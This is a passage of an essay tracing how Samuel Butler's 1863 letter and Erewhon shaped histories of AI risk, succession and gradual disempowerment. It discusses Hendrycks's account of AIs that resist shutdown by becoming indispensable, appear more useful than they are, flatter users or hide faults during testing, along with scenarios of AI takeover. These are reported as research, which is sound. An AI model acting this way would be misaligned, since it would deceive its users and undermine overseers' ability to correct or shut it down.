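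Dyson (2020) returned to Butler openly in *Analogia*, a partial memoir with a chapter called "Erewhon Revisited", the title Butler gave to the novel's sequel. According to Chivers (2020), in *Where will our inventions lead*, a review for The Spectator, the essay discusses Butler's novel and how evolution applies to machines, and the book ends with the claim that the machines we call servers "have become our masters". Chivers found this too pat. The claim also closely resembles the sentence in the treatise about the servant gliding into the master.

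Dyson divides the history of technology into four epochs. In the first, people had only what they could make by hand. In the second, when Butler was writing, machines began making other machines. In the third, digital codes began copying themselves. In the fourth, which has already begun, nature and machines have sided with each other, and people are "still in the loop but no longer in control". In 1997 Dyson only suspected that nature favoured the machines, but by 2020 he wrote that this had happened while hardly anyone noticed.

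Dyson doesn't think a machine has taken over from us. In passages that The Marginalian quotes, he gives the example of a traffic map, which controls the flow of traffic because drivers follow it while it tracks them. Nobody controls the map. He says it is therefore a mistake to blame "the algorithm", since no identifiable algorithm is in charge. This is closer to the treatise than to Turing's forecast, because people lose control through many separate decisions that each seem sensible. But Dyson disagrees with the Erewhonian author about the remedy. "Nothing is to be gained by resisting the advance of the discrete-state machines," he writes, meaning digital computers. He expects them to be absorbed in time into something larger and more like nature.

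Reviewers of *Analogia* repeated Suber's complaint almost twenty years later. Chivers and Booklist's reviewer both enjoyed the book, but Chivers thought it read like a series of introductions to a great work that never arrives, and Booklist's reviewer considered it more an attempt to make peace with the smallness of humanity than a scientific argument.

Dyson has influenced Butler's reputation whether or not his theory is right. The technology writer Nicholas Carr says on his blog, Rough Type, that he knew the 1863 letter mainly through Dyson's quotations until he found a copy online. He then reprinted it in full, with the date 1865. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Kingdom of Machines*, a blog essay recommending *Erewhon*, suggests that many people who have heard of Butler did so through Dyson's book. Neither source is a survey, but they document Dyson sending readers back to Butler himself, which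 Turing's half-sentence in 1951 has not been shown to have done.

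## How did Butler become the usual starting point in histories of AI risk?

Butler wasn't the first person to worry in print that machines might outthink people. In 1847 Richard Thornton, editor of the religious journal the *Primitive Expounder*, attacked mechanical calculators and wondered whether better ones might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas that no human mind would understand. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of intelligent machines, calls this perhaps the first speculation about existential risk from computing devices. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Russell adds that Thornton's remark stayed obscure.

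Thornton's machines, which mend their own defects, are closer to Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion than Butler's steam engines are. In the lines Russell quotes, though, Thornton's machines outthink people but don't rule them, so Butler still has a good claim to the earliest forecast of a machine takeover.

Dyson's 1997 book made the 1863 letter better known. AI risk writers also had their own source, a list of old ideas that Luke Muehlhauser posted in 2012.

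### Muehlhauser's timeline

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe in the order they appeared, up to 1993. He posted the list on LessWrong, a forum where many AI risk writers worked out their arguments. He was then running the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and which later turned to studying AI's dangers. Muehlhauser's references don't include Dyson, and he doesn't say how he found Butler.

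Muehlhauser's first entry is the 1863 letter, which he labels "Machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity", adding that Butler recommended relinquishment. He quotes two passages. The first starts with Cellarius's remark that people are creating their own successors and ends with machines holding "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". The second is the call for war to the death against the machines. An ellipsis in the first quotation replaces nearly half the letter, including Cellarius's praise of the machines and his forecast that they will be kind masters. Muehlhauser mentions *Erewhon* only in a "see also" note, alongside a 1932 story by John W. Campbell.

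Muehlhauser's timeline lists Turing under 1951, for saying that machines might take over soon after they learned to think. Muehlhauser quotes the end of the heretical lecture as far as "take control" and replaces the next ten words, which refer to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, with an ellipsis. He gives Turing's 1950 paper no entry because he thinks it concerns only whether AI is possible, but its bibliography lists the machine chapters of *Erewhon*. The timeline therefore omits both places where Turing named Butler, and nothing connects its entries for the two men, which are 88 years apart.

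Cutting Turing's mention of Butler makes sense for Muehlhauser's purpose, because it points back to an old idea and he credits each writer with what was new. In Turing's case, that was the speed of the change. But Muehlhauser also wanted to show that ideas about AI risk developed as they "passed from mind to mind", and the words he cut would have been the only place in his quotations where a writer names an earlier one on his list.

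When a reader doubted that the post was worth writing, Muehlhauser replied that the history could help people estimate how often others "independently come to conclusions about AI risk". But Turing had read Butler, so anyone who used the timeline for that would wrongly count them as two independent cases.

A second reader complained that Muehlhauser had picked only people who believed in the danger. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. One such critic was a character in Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Muehlhauser had listed under "see also". The character, an Erewhonian writer, argues that machines are human limbs and not a rival race. He doesn't discuss machines that improve themselves, so he answers only part of what the AI risk writers of 2012 believed.

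Using the letter instead of the novel also makes one argument look newer than it is. In his entry for 1966, Muehlhauser quotes an author named Cade, who expected nations to hand their decisions to intelligent machines because any nation that refused would be dominated by nations that had already handed theirs over. The Erewhonian author in the 1872 novel had described much the same trap for owners of machinery, but the letter doesn't contain this argument.

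Muehlhauser also read the old authors because he thought there was a remote chance of finding a good idea he hadn't met elsewhere, but he reported that he hadn't found one. So he valued Butler as history and didn't expect AI risk writers to learn anything from him.

LessWrong's wiki has a short, anonymous history of AI risk thought that is based on Muehlhauser's work but leaves out more of the detail. It also begins with the 1863 letter and says, in almost Muehlhauser's words, that machines could replace humans as "the dominant agents on Earth", but it doesn't mention that Butler wanted the machines destroyed. It then says that science fiction writers "picked up" the idea, naming Čapek and Campbell. Muehlhauser had only listed these writers in order of date, and the wiki offers no evidence that either of them had read Butler. Turing appears just once, for his 1950 prediction about machines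 that converse like people. The wiki omits his forecast of a takeover and the lecture from which Muehlhauser had cut Butler's name.

### Two historians of evolving machines

Taylor and Dorin came to Butler from another field, artificial life, whose researchers try to build systems that reproduce and evolve. In 2018 they complained that people debating the future of AI rarely looked back further than the 1940s and 1950s, and they set out to describe the earlier history.

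Of these writers, only Taylor and Dorin use all three of Butler's early texts on machines, and they show that he kept changing his mind. His letter described machines as a rival race, but his 1865 article described them as extensions of the human body that change people by changing the world they grow up in. They argue that by 1872 he thought market economics drove people and machines to evolve together, and feared that the machines were living off their makers. They quote the novel's line that machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". Neither Muehlhauser nor the LessWrong wiki covers Butler's economic argument.

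Taylor and Dorin use Butler to argue that today's debate continues a conversation more than 150 years old, though most of the writers they list may not have read one another. They acknowledge that they searched mainly in English, and they think the works may lean towards dystopia because young white men wrote most of them. Their list therefore shows which fears reached print, mainly in English, but is a poor guide to how common those fears were.

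Their detailed history, which gives the fullest account of Butler's machine writings, stops in the 1950s because they consider the later story better known. They don't cite Turing, Butler's most famous reader, although his lecture falls within their period.

### Russell and the novel

Russell wrote about Butler a year later, drawing on *Erewhon*. He introduces the book with what he calls the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only if people let them. Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are much more intelligent than they are.

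He calls the machine chapters "eerily prescient" of today's debate. To represent the anti-machinists he quotes the passage on creating our successors, the choice between suffering now and being "gradually superseded", and the line about bondage that steals up on people noiselessly, though the Erewhonian author attributes that line to the complacent. The passage on successors reworks the sentence that opens Muehlhauser's quotation from the letter. In the 1863 letter Butler wrote that the machines' self-acting power would be to them what intellect has been to people, while in the novel this power will be "better than any intellect".

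Russell also quotes the opposing theory, that machines are "extra-corporeal limbs", and says it anticipates a modern argument that humans and machines will live in symbiosis. He thinks Butler was "of two minds", because the narrator mocks the Erewhonians for letting a learned philosopher talk them out of their common sense, yet describes a pleasant country. Muehlhauser's timeline doesn't mention that Butler wrote a reply to the warning.

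Russell then says that Turing "evidently" knew Butler's story, and quotes the end of the heretical lecture with the reference to *Erewhon* intact. He goes on to Turing's radio talk and to Frank Herbert's 1965 science fiction novel *Dune*, in which a war called the Butlerian Jihad has led to a commandment against making machines like the human mind.

But Russell doesn't want his readers to imitate the Erewhonians. He calls all these responses drastic and says they reflect "inchoate fears". If fear were the only guide, he says, the only plausible policy would be to ban human-level general-purpose AI, and he recoils from that. He thinks such AI would be worth thousands of trillions of dollars, so the momentum behind it would overwhelm a philosopher's vague objections, "no matter how great his or her 'reputation for especial learning'", a phrase he borrows from Butler. He also thinks a ban would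 be hard to write or enforce, because mathematicians make much of the progress on whiteboards and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid.

Butler therefore gives the problem a history in Russell's book, and he also represents the kind of worry that Russell hopes to replace with a more exact one. Russell argues that designers give machines fixed objectives, that people can't specify their objectives completely or correctly, and that a capable machine will pursue the faulty version and resist being switched off. Nothing like this is in *Erewhon*, where the danger comes from what people want and would exist even if every machine worked perfectly.

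Russell soon dropped the Butler reference from his own writing. In 2021 the British magazine Prospect reported on his Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series, and noted that Turing had cited *Erewhon*. But in *If We Succeed*, an essay the next year for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell ends his quotation from Turing's lecture at "take control", before the mention of Butler.

This cut does more harm than Muehlhauser's, because *Erewhon* was Turing's only hint about how the machines would take control. Russell gives his own explanation, believing that Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives that conflict with human benefit. The lecture gives this slight support, since the schoolmaster's pleasure and pain keys are a kind of objective. But Turing never connects the keys with the takeover, and the Erewhonian author's case doesn't depend on machines having objectives.

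### Butler in one sentence

By 2023 an academic history could mention Butler's letter without describing or quoting it. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) write that humans have long feared that their creations would turn against them, and give as examples Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics and Butler's "Darwin among the Machines". They then begin the history itself with Turing's 1950 paper and Good, and say that the risks of AI are far greater than those in "mere cautionary tales of human hubris".

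The chapter describes how a field grew from speculation into a discipline, and it includes Butler to show by contrast how far the field has come. Burden and colleagues list his letter with fiction, but of Butler's two famous machine texts, it is the one that contains no fiction. It has no characters or plot, and Cellarius argues from the history of machines and from Darwin's theory to a conclusion and a policy.

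### The letter goes round again

In January 2025 Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, shared the letter online, and technology news sites wrote about it. Jacobs, in *In 1863, one man warned us about AI*, wrote on TechSpot that the letter "may contain the first published argument for halting technological progress" to keep machines from dominating humanity. Jacobs is wise to say "may", but the claim is narrower than LessWrong's. Thornton is not a counterexample to it, since in the lines Russell quotes he complains about calculators without asking anyone to stop making them.

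In TechSpot, Jacobs called the letter "remarkably prophetic" and quoted a sentence that Muehlhauser had replaced with an ellipsis, "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them." Muehlhauser had chosen the lines about supremacy and war, while this sentence describes people slowly giving way, which is closer to what AI risk writers now call gradual disempowerment.

Butler's 1863 letter had never really been lost. In 2022 The Marginalian presented it as a prophecy of AI in an essay about the algorithms that decide which poems and pictures people see on social media such as Instagram. Anarchist History of New Zealand's *1863* (2024) marked the letter's anniversary by announcing that Butler's "warnings about Artificial Intelligence" had appeared on that day, in a two-year-old newspaper in a twelve-year-old colony. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from the 1950s, and Butler, writing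 as Cellarius, had discussed watches and steam engines. *1863* treated the letter as local history that had since become relevant to the rest of the world.

### An old warning, used both ways

Citing a writer as early as Butler helps people who worry about AI answer the common suspicion that their fear is a fad produced by films or the latest chatbot. Butler was writing some eighty years before the first electronic computers, so his worry can't have come from either. The blogger at Utopia or Dystopia made this point in 2014 when he recommended *Erewhon* to people following the new debate among scientists about machines and the fate of humanity, writing that Butler "had gotten there first".

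But the early date of Butler's warning can't show that the worry is right, and some critics take such early fears as a sign that it is wrong. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that people have been scared "at the rise of every technology innovation" because they don't know what it will do to them. His example was weavers attacking looms, but Butler's 1863 letter, which called for the destruction of all machines, fits his argument better.

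Russell answered Etzioni in a magazine article adapted from *Human Compatible*, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He listed people who had raised concerns and could not be called ignorant of the subject, among them Turing, Wiener, Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Butler isn't on the list, although he has several pages in the book. Unlike Turing, he would have added almost nothing to an argument about expertise. Writing as Cellarius, he regrets that his knowledge "both of natural history and of machinery is too small" for him to classify machines properly.

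Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old fears about new technology, is the obvious place to look for Butler as an example of needless alarm. Its *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* compares him with Yudkowsky, who it says is warning of "an end times" a century and a half later. It reprints the whole letter, which it says must be seen in full "to be believed", and includes a recording of an AI reading it aloud. The introduction says that Butler expected hostile creatures, though Cellarius expects kind ones.

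Pessimists Archive's exclamation mark and comparison with Yudkowsky suggest that the alarm was needless, but its introduction gives no reason to think so. Some of its readers disagreed. One found "a lot of truth" in the letter because so many people now work and socialise through machines. Another said that the real pessimists were those who doubted that people could build an AI powerful enough to destroy the world.

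People who cite the letter as a false alarm have a good case against its remedy but a weak one against its prediction. Cellarius expects machines to overtake people "in the course of ages" and gives no date, so 163 years without a takeover are very little evidence against him. The progress of AI since then is somewhat stronger evidence in his favour, though he had no idea how such machines would work. But he also wanted war on the machines proclaimed "instantly". Had anyone obeyed him in 1863, a great many people would have died without the machines that fed and clothed them, to escape a danger that was at least several generations away.

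### Why the letter and not the novel?

Muehlhauser, the LessWrong wiki, Burden and colleagues, Pessimists Archive and the journalists of 2025 all used the letter. Russell used the novel, as Turing had, and Taylor and Dorin used both. This sample is small and leaves out most literary critics, who naturally write about *Erewhon*, but among people writing about AI risk the letter is clearly the more common choice.

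Anyone looking for the first warning will prefer Butler's 1863 letter to the 1872 novel, and Butler encouraged this by saying in the preface to his revised edition that the letter was the first part of *Erewhon* he wrote. The letter is also short enough for a newsletter to print whole, while the novel's three chapters on machines are long and make little sense to someone who doesn't know why the country has a museum of broken watches. Dyson must also have helped by giving his book the same title as the letter.

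The letter is also much easier to quote safely because it has one speaker, who introduces his view with "Our opinion is". A writer who quotes *The Book of the Machines* first has to work out who is speaking. However, Butler signed the letter with a pseudonym, "Cellarius", and argued the opposite two years later.

People who choose the novel usually want a story or a debate. Russell, for example, wanted both sides of an argument. The podcast episode *Butler on Machines* treats *Erewhon* as a strange book about how societies organise themselves that also contains "an eerie prophecy" of intelligent machines. An essay in Sci Phi Journal, a science fiction magazine, comes to the novel through Frank Herbert's *Dune*, whose glossary describes the Butlerian Jihad as a crusade against thinking machines that lasted 93 years and ended long before the story begins.

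The Butlerian Jihad in *Dune* is much closer to *Erewhon* than to Butler's Cellarius letter. In both novels the war is over, the machines are gone and a ban is still in force, whereas Cellarius only calls for a war. Pessimists Archive nevertheless says the letter "is thought to have inspired" the Jihad.

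## Did Butler foresee machine succession and gradual disempowerment?

Butler foresaw succession, in which machines replace humans as the leading kind of being on Earth. He wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. It is harder to say whether he also foresaw gradual disempowerment. The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose their influence little by little as machines take over their roles in the economy, culture and the state, without any machine seizing power. The treatise in *Erewhon* explains very well why people would go on improving machines that weaken them. But it hardly considers machines that make people's decisions for them, and the modern argument depends on such machines.

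### Succession as good news

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the modern case for welcoming succession in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots to match and then surpass human intelligence, and he thought of them as our children because people would have built their minds. Humans would live off the robots' work for a while. Then the robots would leave to seek their fortunes in the wider universe, as grown children do, and their aged parents would "silently fade away". Moravec also expected people to be able to avoid this fate by copying their minds into machines and so keeping up with the robots.

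Taylor and Dorin count Moravec among the writers who have recently drawn attention to the idea of runaway machine progress, which they think Butler foreshadowed. They don't suggest that Moravec took it from Butler.

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, collects the views of several later figures who welcome machine succession in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in order to argue against them. He retells the physicist Max Tegmark's account of a debate in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, described digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber accepts that humans won't always be the crown of creation, and finds greatness in being "a tiny part of a much grander scheme". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them, expects superhuman AI to be "beyond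 humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad."

In a 2023 talk, Sutton urged people to prepare for succession and not to fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable. He reasoned that nobody governs all of humanity, so it can't settle on one policy; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; that they won't stop when machines reach the human level; and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AIs or AI-enhanced people will succeed us.

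Butler's novel contains a reply to the first of these steps. The Erewhonians settle on one policy after a civil war that halves the population, and the policy lasts for centuries. But mountains cut their country off from Europe, and the story has no rival nation with steam engines, whereas a real country that destroyed its machines in 1872 would have had neighbours that kept theirs.

The complacent people whom the Erewhonian author quotes welcome succession because they think human beings will live more comfortably as the machines' domestic animals. Moravec, by contrast, can accept a future in which people eventually get nothing, because he values what the successors will go on to do. Cellarius is closer to Moravec, since he admires the machines for themselves, although he wants people to destroy them.

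Sutton told Patel that people have some choice about whether to see AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. The Erewhonian author is horrified even by kind machines, and he gives no good reason for others to feel the same.

Hendrycks thinks that many people who welcome succession confuse evolution with progress. Evolution left humans with an appetite for sugar and fat that makes them ill when food is plentiful, and it drove animals into arms races of claws, shells and poisons that often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. Competing AIs might likewise end up in constant conflict and suffer from it, so succession could turn out badly for the successors too. He also argues against rushing to fill the universe with digital minds. Slowing down would put at most a few galaxies a year out of reach, which he considers trivial compared with the risk of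 ruining the whole future.

These arguments are better than the Erewhonian author's, but they only give reasons to refuse selfish or miserable successors, whereas he refuses kind and happy ones.

### Butler among the accelerationists

Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton do not mention Butler in the remarks that Hendrycks quotes. Accelerationists have made more use of him. They are a loose group of philosophers and political writers who would rather push capitalism and its technology further than resist them. In 2014 Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian reprinted *The Book of the Machines* in *#ACCELERATE*, an anthology of accelerationist writing from Sequence Press. They placed it in the opening section, "Anticipations", after Karl Marx's notes on machinery and before an essay by Nikolai Fyodorov, a Russian philosopher who wanted science to raise the dead. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in the journal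 *Radical Philosophy*, describes this as the beginning of a genealogy that suits the editors' enthusiasm for technology.

In notes written in 1858, Marx describes factory workers as the mere "conscious linkages" of an automatic system of machinery. The Erewhonian author's stokers and miners, who spend their lives tending engines, are in much the same position. Butler can't have read Marx's notes, because they were not published until 1939.

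Accelerationists could also have met Butler through Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, two French philosophers whom many of them admire. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and Guattari discuss *The Book of the Machines* and its example of the red clover, which needs a bumblebee to reproduce. They value the treatise because it blurs the line between living things and machines. If the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, the clover isn't a self-contained unit, and the steam engine isn't one either if engineers are part of its reproductive system. This borrowing is documented, but Deleuze and Guattari are interested in what a machine is and say little about who will be in charge.

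The British philosopher Nick Land, the best-known accelerationist, came closer to the forecast. In a 1993 essay he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources. The Erewhonian author said that machines get people to do their struggling for them. Land's version has the same structure but replaces the steam engine with the whole economy. He may have got the idea from Deleuze and Guattari, Marx or science fiction, so the resemblance alone doesn't tie it to Butler.

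Admirers of intelligent machines can use the treatise's account of why people don't stop developing machines and ignore its conclusion that they must. Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* does this openly, calling Butler's foresight "staggering" and his conclusion "ultimately Luddite".

### Breeding machines and selecting AIs

Among AI risk writers, Hendrycks makes the argument closest to Butler's application of Darwin to machines, but he doesn't cite Butler. His references include Darwin, I. J. Good on ultraintelligent machines, and writers who have applied natural selection to ideas and universes. He says people have worried about superior machines since the age of the steam engine, but his example is John Henry, the American folk hero who beat a steam drill and died of the effort.

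Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread more than others. None of these conditions requires genes or bodies, so he applies them to anything that people copy, such as web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow and broke on many websites, and they adopted Chrome, which its rivals then imitated. AIs meet the conditions too, because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever works best.

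So far, he is restating Cellarius's letter with better definitions. Cellarius had already treated usefulness to people as a kind of natural selection among machines, and his example of watches and clocks is similar to the later one of browsers.

Unlike Butler, Hendrycks also argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. He asks readers to imagine two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so tightly built into daily operations that switching it off would be a great nuisance. People are much more likely to switch off the first, so the second survives and spreads. An AI can also spread by appearing more useful than it is, or by telling its users what they want to hear.

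Butler's machines spread because they really are useful. An owner can measure how much coal each engine burns and choose the one that burns least. In Hendrycks's examples people also choose, but the result depends partly on what they failed to notice.

People may also stop choosing altogether. Hendrycks expects AIs to take over the development of new AIs, after which a generation might last minutes, and millions or billions of generations could pass within one human lifetime. Because evolution depends on the number of generations, he thinks AIs could drift very far from what their first designers intended. The Erewhonian author is also impressed by how quickly machines change, but in his account people still breed them. He thinks machines may one day reproduce more simply, but he doesn't say they will do so without people.

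In an appendix, Hendrycks argues that the distinction between natural selection and artificial selection, such as a breeder picking the woolliest sheep, isn't useful for AI development. AI companies do choose traits, but they choose whichever ones keep them competitive, and those may not be the ones they would choose if they had no rivals. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. The Erewhonian author would probably agree, since he says that an owner who neglects to improve his machines falls behind and may die, and he doesn't believe that anyone has free will.

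The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think this underestimates the breeder. In *The Selfish Machine*, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's scheme, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They argue that the more that intelligent planners direct the process from above, the less reason there is to expect AI systems to have the instincts of wild animals. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people breed for docility. A forum post with the same title shows how much the two sides agree on. It accepts that AI systems form lines of descent and that the market "constantly weeds out unsuccessful AIs", and disputes only that this makes them selfish. The dispute reached general readers in May 2026 with Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

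Which side is right depends largely on whether the breeder can detect faults. A farmer soon finds out whether a dog bites. Hendrycks worries about faults that stay hidden during testing, and compares them to the Volkswagen software that cut cars' emissions only during official tests. People with good tests and plenty of time could probably breed obedient AIs, as Boudry and Friederich expect, but competition leaves them less time.

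The Erewhonian author can ignore this dispute, because his forecast doesn't require selfish machines. People would become just as dependent if every engine did exactly what its driver wanted. His treatise also describes domestication, but of people by machines.

### When nothing needs people

The complacent Erewhonians trust the machines because the machines will need people. Cellarius had made the same argument in 1863, but with a limit. In a passage Taylor and Dorin highlight, he says machines depend on people even to continue their species until "the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed" in a way that people can hardly yet conceive. He doesn't discuss whether the machines would still be kind to people after that.

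Hendrycks, who is not discussing Butler, is pessimistic about whether AIs would treat humans well. Creatures that can repay a favour have a reason to help each other, but people rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens have little to offer. We can't count on kinship either, since cows are much more closely related to us than AIs are, and that hasn't made us kind to cows. He considers designing AIs to depend on human wellbeing, much as reef corals depend on the algae that live inside them. But he expects AIs that manage without people to be more efficient, so competition would keep working against such a design.

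Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the problem to the whole of society without assuming that any AI is selfish. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines the better-known danger of AI systems seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up just as powerless even if no AI system ever seized power.

The gradual disempowerment argument starts from the question of why large institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people control them deliberately, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that institutions can't run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on, so an institution that treats people too badly harms itself. Nobody had to design this second kind of control, and it disappears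 if the institution finds a substitute for people.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people next, as machines become more competitive at almost everything society requires, including labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. Decision-makers will then feel pressure to use fewer people, and those who resist will lose their positions to those who don't, so the overall result can come about without anyone wanting it.

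People then become less necessary in each part of society. In the economy, people whose work has lost its value have less bargaining power and less money to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. In culture, AIs can produce what people read and watch, and states that control those AIs gain more influence over what people believe.

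Kulveit and colleagues then explain why one part of society can't easily rescue another. If citizens vote to protect human jobs, for instance, the companies that gain by replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which weakens the protection and makes the companies richer still. Each safeguard relies on an institution that also needs people less and less. Since people require a lot of land, energy and other resources to live well, a permanent loss of influence could end in human extinction.

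*Gradual Disempowerment* does not mention Butler in its text or references. It appeared in January 2025, the same month that a post by Peter Wildeford recirculated Butler's 1863 letter online. But Wildeford read the letter as an early call to pause or stop AI, and TechSpot reported it that way. Nobody seems to have linked Butler with gradual disempowerment in print since then, so the ideas are similar but there is no documented borrowing.

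### One mill in two centuries

Hendrycks compares a business that refuses to use AI to a clothing company that insists on hand looms. A cotton mill can be a test case for both Butler's argument and the newer one.

In the Erewhonian author's version, a rival mill installs a better engine and sells cheaper cloth. The owner must buy one too or lose his customers, so he does. He does well, his customers like their cheap shirts, and the engine-builder puts his profits into designing the next engine. After a generation or two, the population has grown too large for hand-weaving to clothe, so nobody can go back. The owner never acted against his own interests, but he and his rivals have together lost the power to stop. The mill is still full of people, though. Stokers feed the boiler, mechanics repair the looms, and the owner decides what to weave.

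*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), an article for TIME magazine, describes a modern version in which a chief executive lets an AI write his letters, then keeps promoting it because it does each job better than the employees. In the mill, the AI might go on to buy the cotton, set the prices, design the cloth and decide whom to dismiss. An owner who checks every decision is slower than one who doesn't, so eventually he signs whatever the AI recommends, and he would lose the mill if he stopped.

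By then nobody is left on the mill floor to go on strike or refuse an order. The mill pays hardly any wages, so its former workers buy less cloth, and it makes cloth for whoever still has money. The government taxes the mill's profits and now collects little from the workers, so it loses less by ignoring them. If they campaign for a law to protect their jobs, the mill can spend some of its profits opposing it.

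The owner faces the same trap in both centuries, because each improvement is good for him and refusing it would ruin him. The Erewhonian author fears that people can't do without machines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that mills and governments will no longer need people, which would remove the protection the complacent Erewhonians were counting on.

| | *The Book of the Machines* (1872) | Natural selection among AIs (2023) | Gradual disempowerment (2025) |
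|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | None | Not necessary, though selfish AIs may resist control | None |
| What drives it | Each owner's gain | Rivalry between companies and between countries | Gains to companies, governments and individuals |
| Those who abstain | Fall behind and perhaps die | Lose to competitors | Lose their places to those who don't |
| What hides the danger | Cheaper food and clothing | AIs that work well for years, so people stop checking them | Cheaper and better services |
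| What machines need from people | Food, repairs and help in reproducing | Less and less | Eventually nothing |
| Machines that decide for people | Almost absent | Central | Central |
| Culture and the state | No separate account | Some discussion of both, mainly as sources of competition | A separate account of each |
| Remedy | Destroy three centuries of improvements | Safety research, regulation and international cooperation | Limits on AI's influence and stronger human institutions |

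The treatise comes closest to describing a machine that makes decisions when it praises calculating machines, but a clerk still chooses the sums and a manager decides what to do with the answers. Handing over decisions matters because people who have lost the habit of making them are poorly placed to notice when something has gone wrong. Butler's second Erewhonian writer, who defends machines, fears that the human body will waste away, while Hendrycks worries about people's abilities and points to those who can barely find their way round their own neighbourhood without a map on their phone.

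The Erewhonian author's remedies differ from modern ones, but not completely. Early in the treatise he asks whether it would be safer to forbid machines "further progress", which resembles a modern proposal to pause AI. He soon decides that people must also destroy their more advanced machines, although he admits that these are harmless, and he never considers keeping machines under supervision.

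Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, and governments to limit how much AIs can gain, for example by keeping people in charge of important decisions. They don't claim this would be enough. In *Position*, the version they presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, they say no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

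### Would owning the machines be enough?

In August 2025, the podcaster Rob Wiblin put to David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, the idea that people might keep their influence by owning the AIs. All the profits would then go to people, who would be richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that ownership had not saved the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution they owned the land and had the political connections, and they could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings once owned everything in principle, and they became figureheads.

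Duvenaud admitted that this was one of the fuzzier parts of his story and that owners might go on collecting a small income forever. The aristocrats are a weak comparison because they missed out on the new wealth, whereas Wiblin's owners would hold it. The aristocrats also lost their position to other humans, and mostly stayed comfortable. The king is a better comparison because he kept his title to the country while other people learned to run it, much as the mill owner keeps the mill but signs whatever the AI puts in front of him.

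Duvenaud doesn't expect people to feel oppressed at first. He thinks almost every service will become cheaper and better, and people may enjoy their luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows. The trouble starts when something basic, such as land or power, runs short. A family on an acre of ground might then look "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that other people, or the AIs themselves, find more deserving. Butler's complacent Erewhonians, by contrast, expected their bondage to remain comfortable.

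Wiblin also found it odd that, in Duvenaud's account, people without jobs would lose their political power, since they would have more time than ever to protest and AIs to help them. Duvenaud thinks they would lose it partly because they would be such effective protesters. A state can tolerate some civil disobedience while most people have to go to work, he said, but not if 30 or 40 per cent of them could spend all day blocking roads. He added that governments allow people considerable freedom because the economy requires it, which would no longer be true. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks democracy spread because countries with educated and free citizens had better armies and economies.

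Competition between countries, which Butler's treatise leaves out, makes this worse. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two nations run by AIs. One devotes itself to satisfying its people's every wish, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second grows more powerful and might take over the first, and it might eventually dispense with its own people too. The governments here compete much as machine owners do in the Erewhonian author's argument. But the scenario depends on people being expensive to look after, and Duvenaud concedes that keeping them alive might be very cheap in a vastly richer economy.

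Duvenaud thinks there is a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That figure covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thinks the most likely future is one in which people are partly disempowered and then lose control of their AIs or face a much faster takeover.

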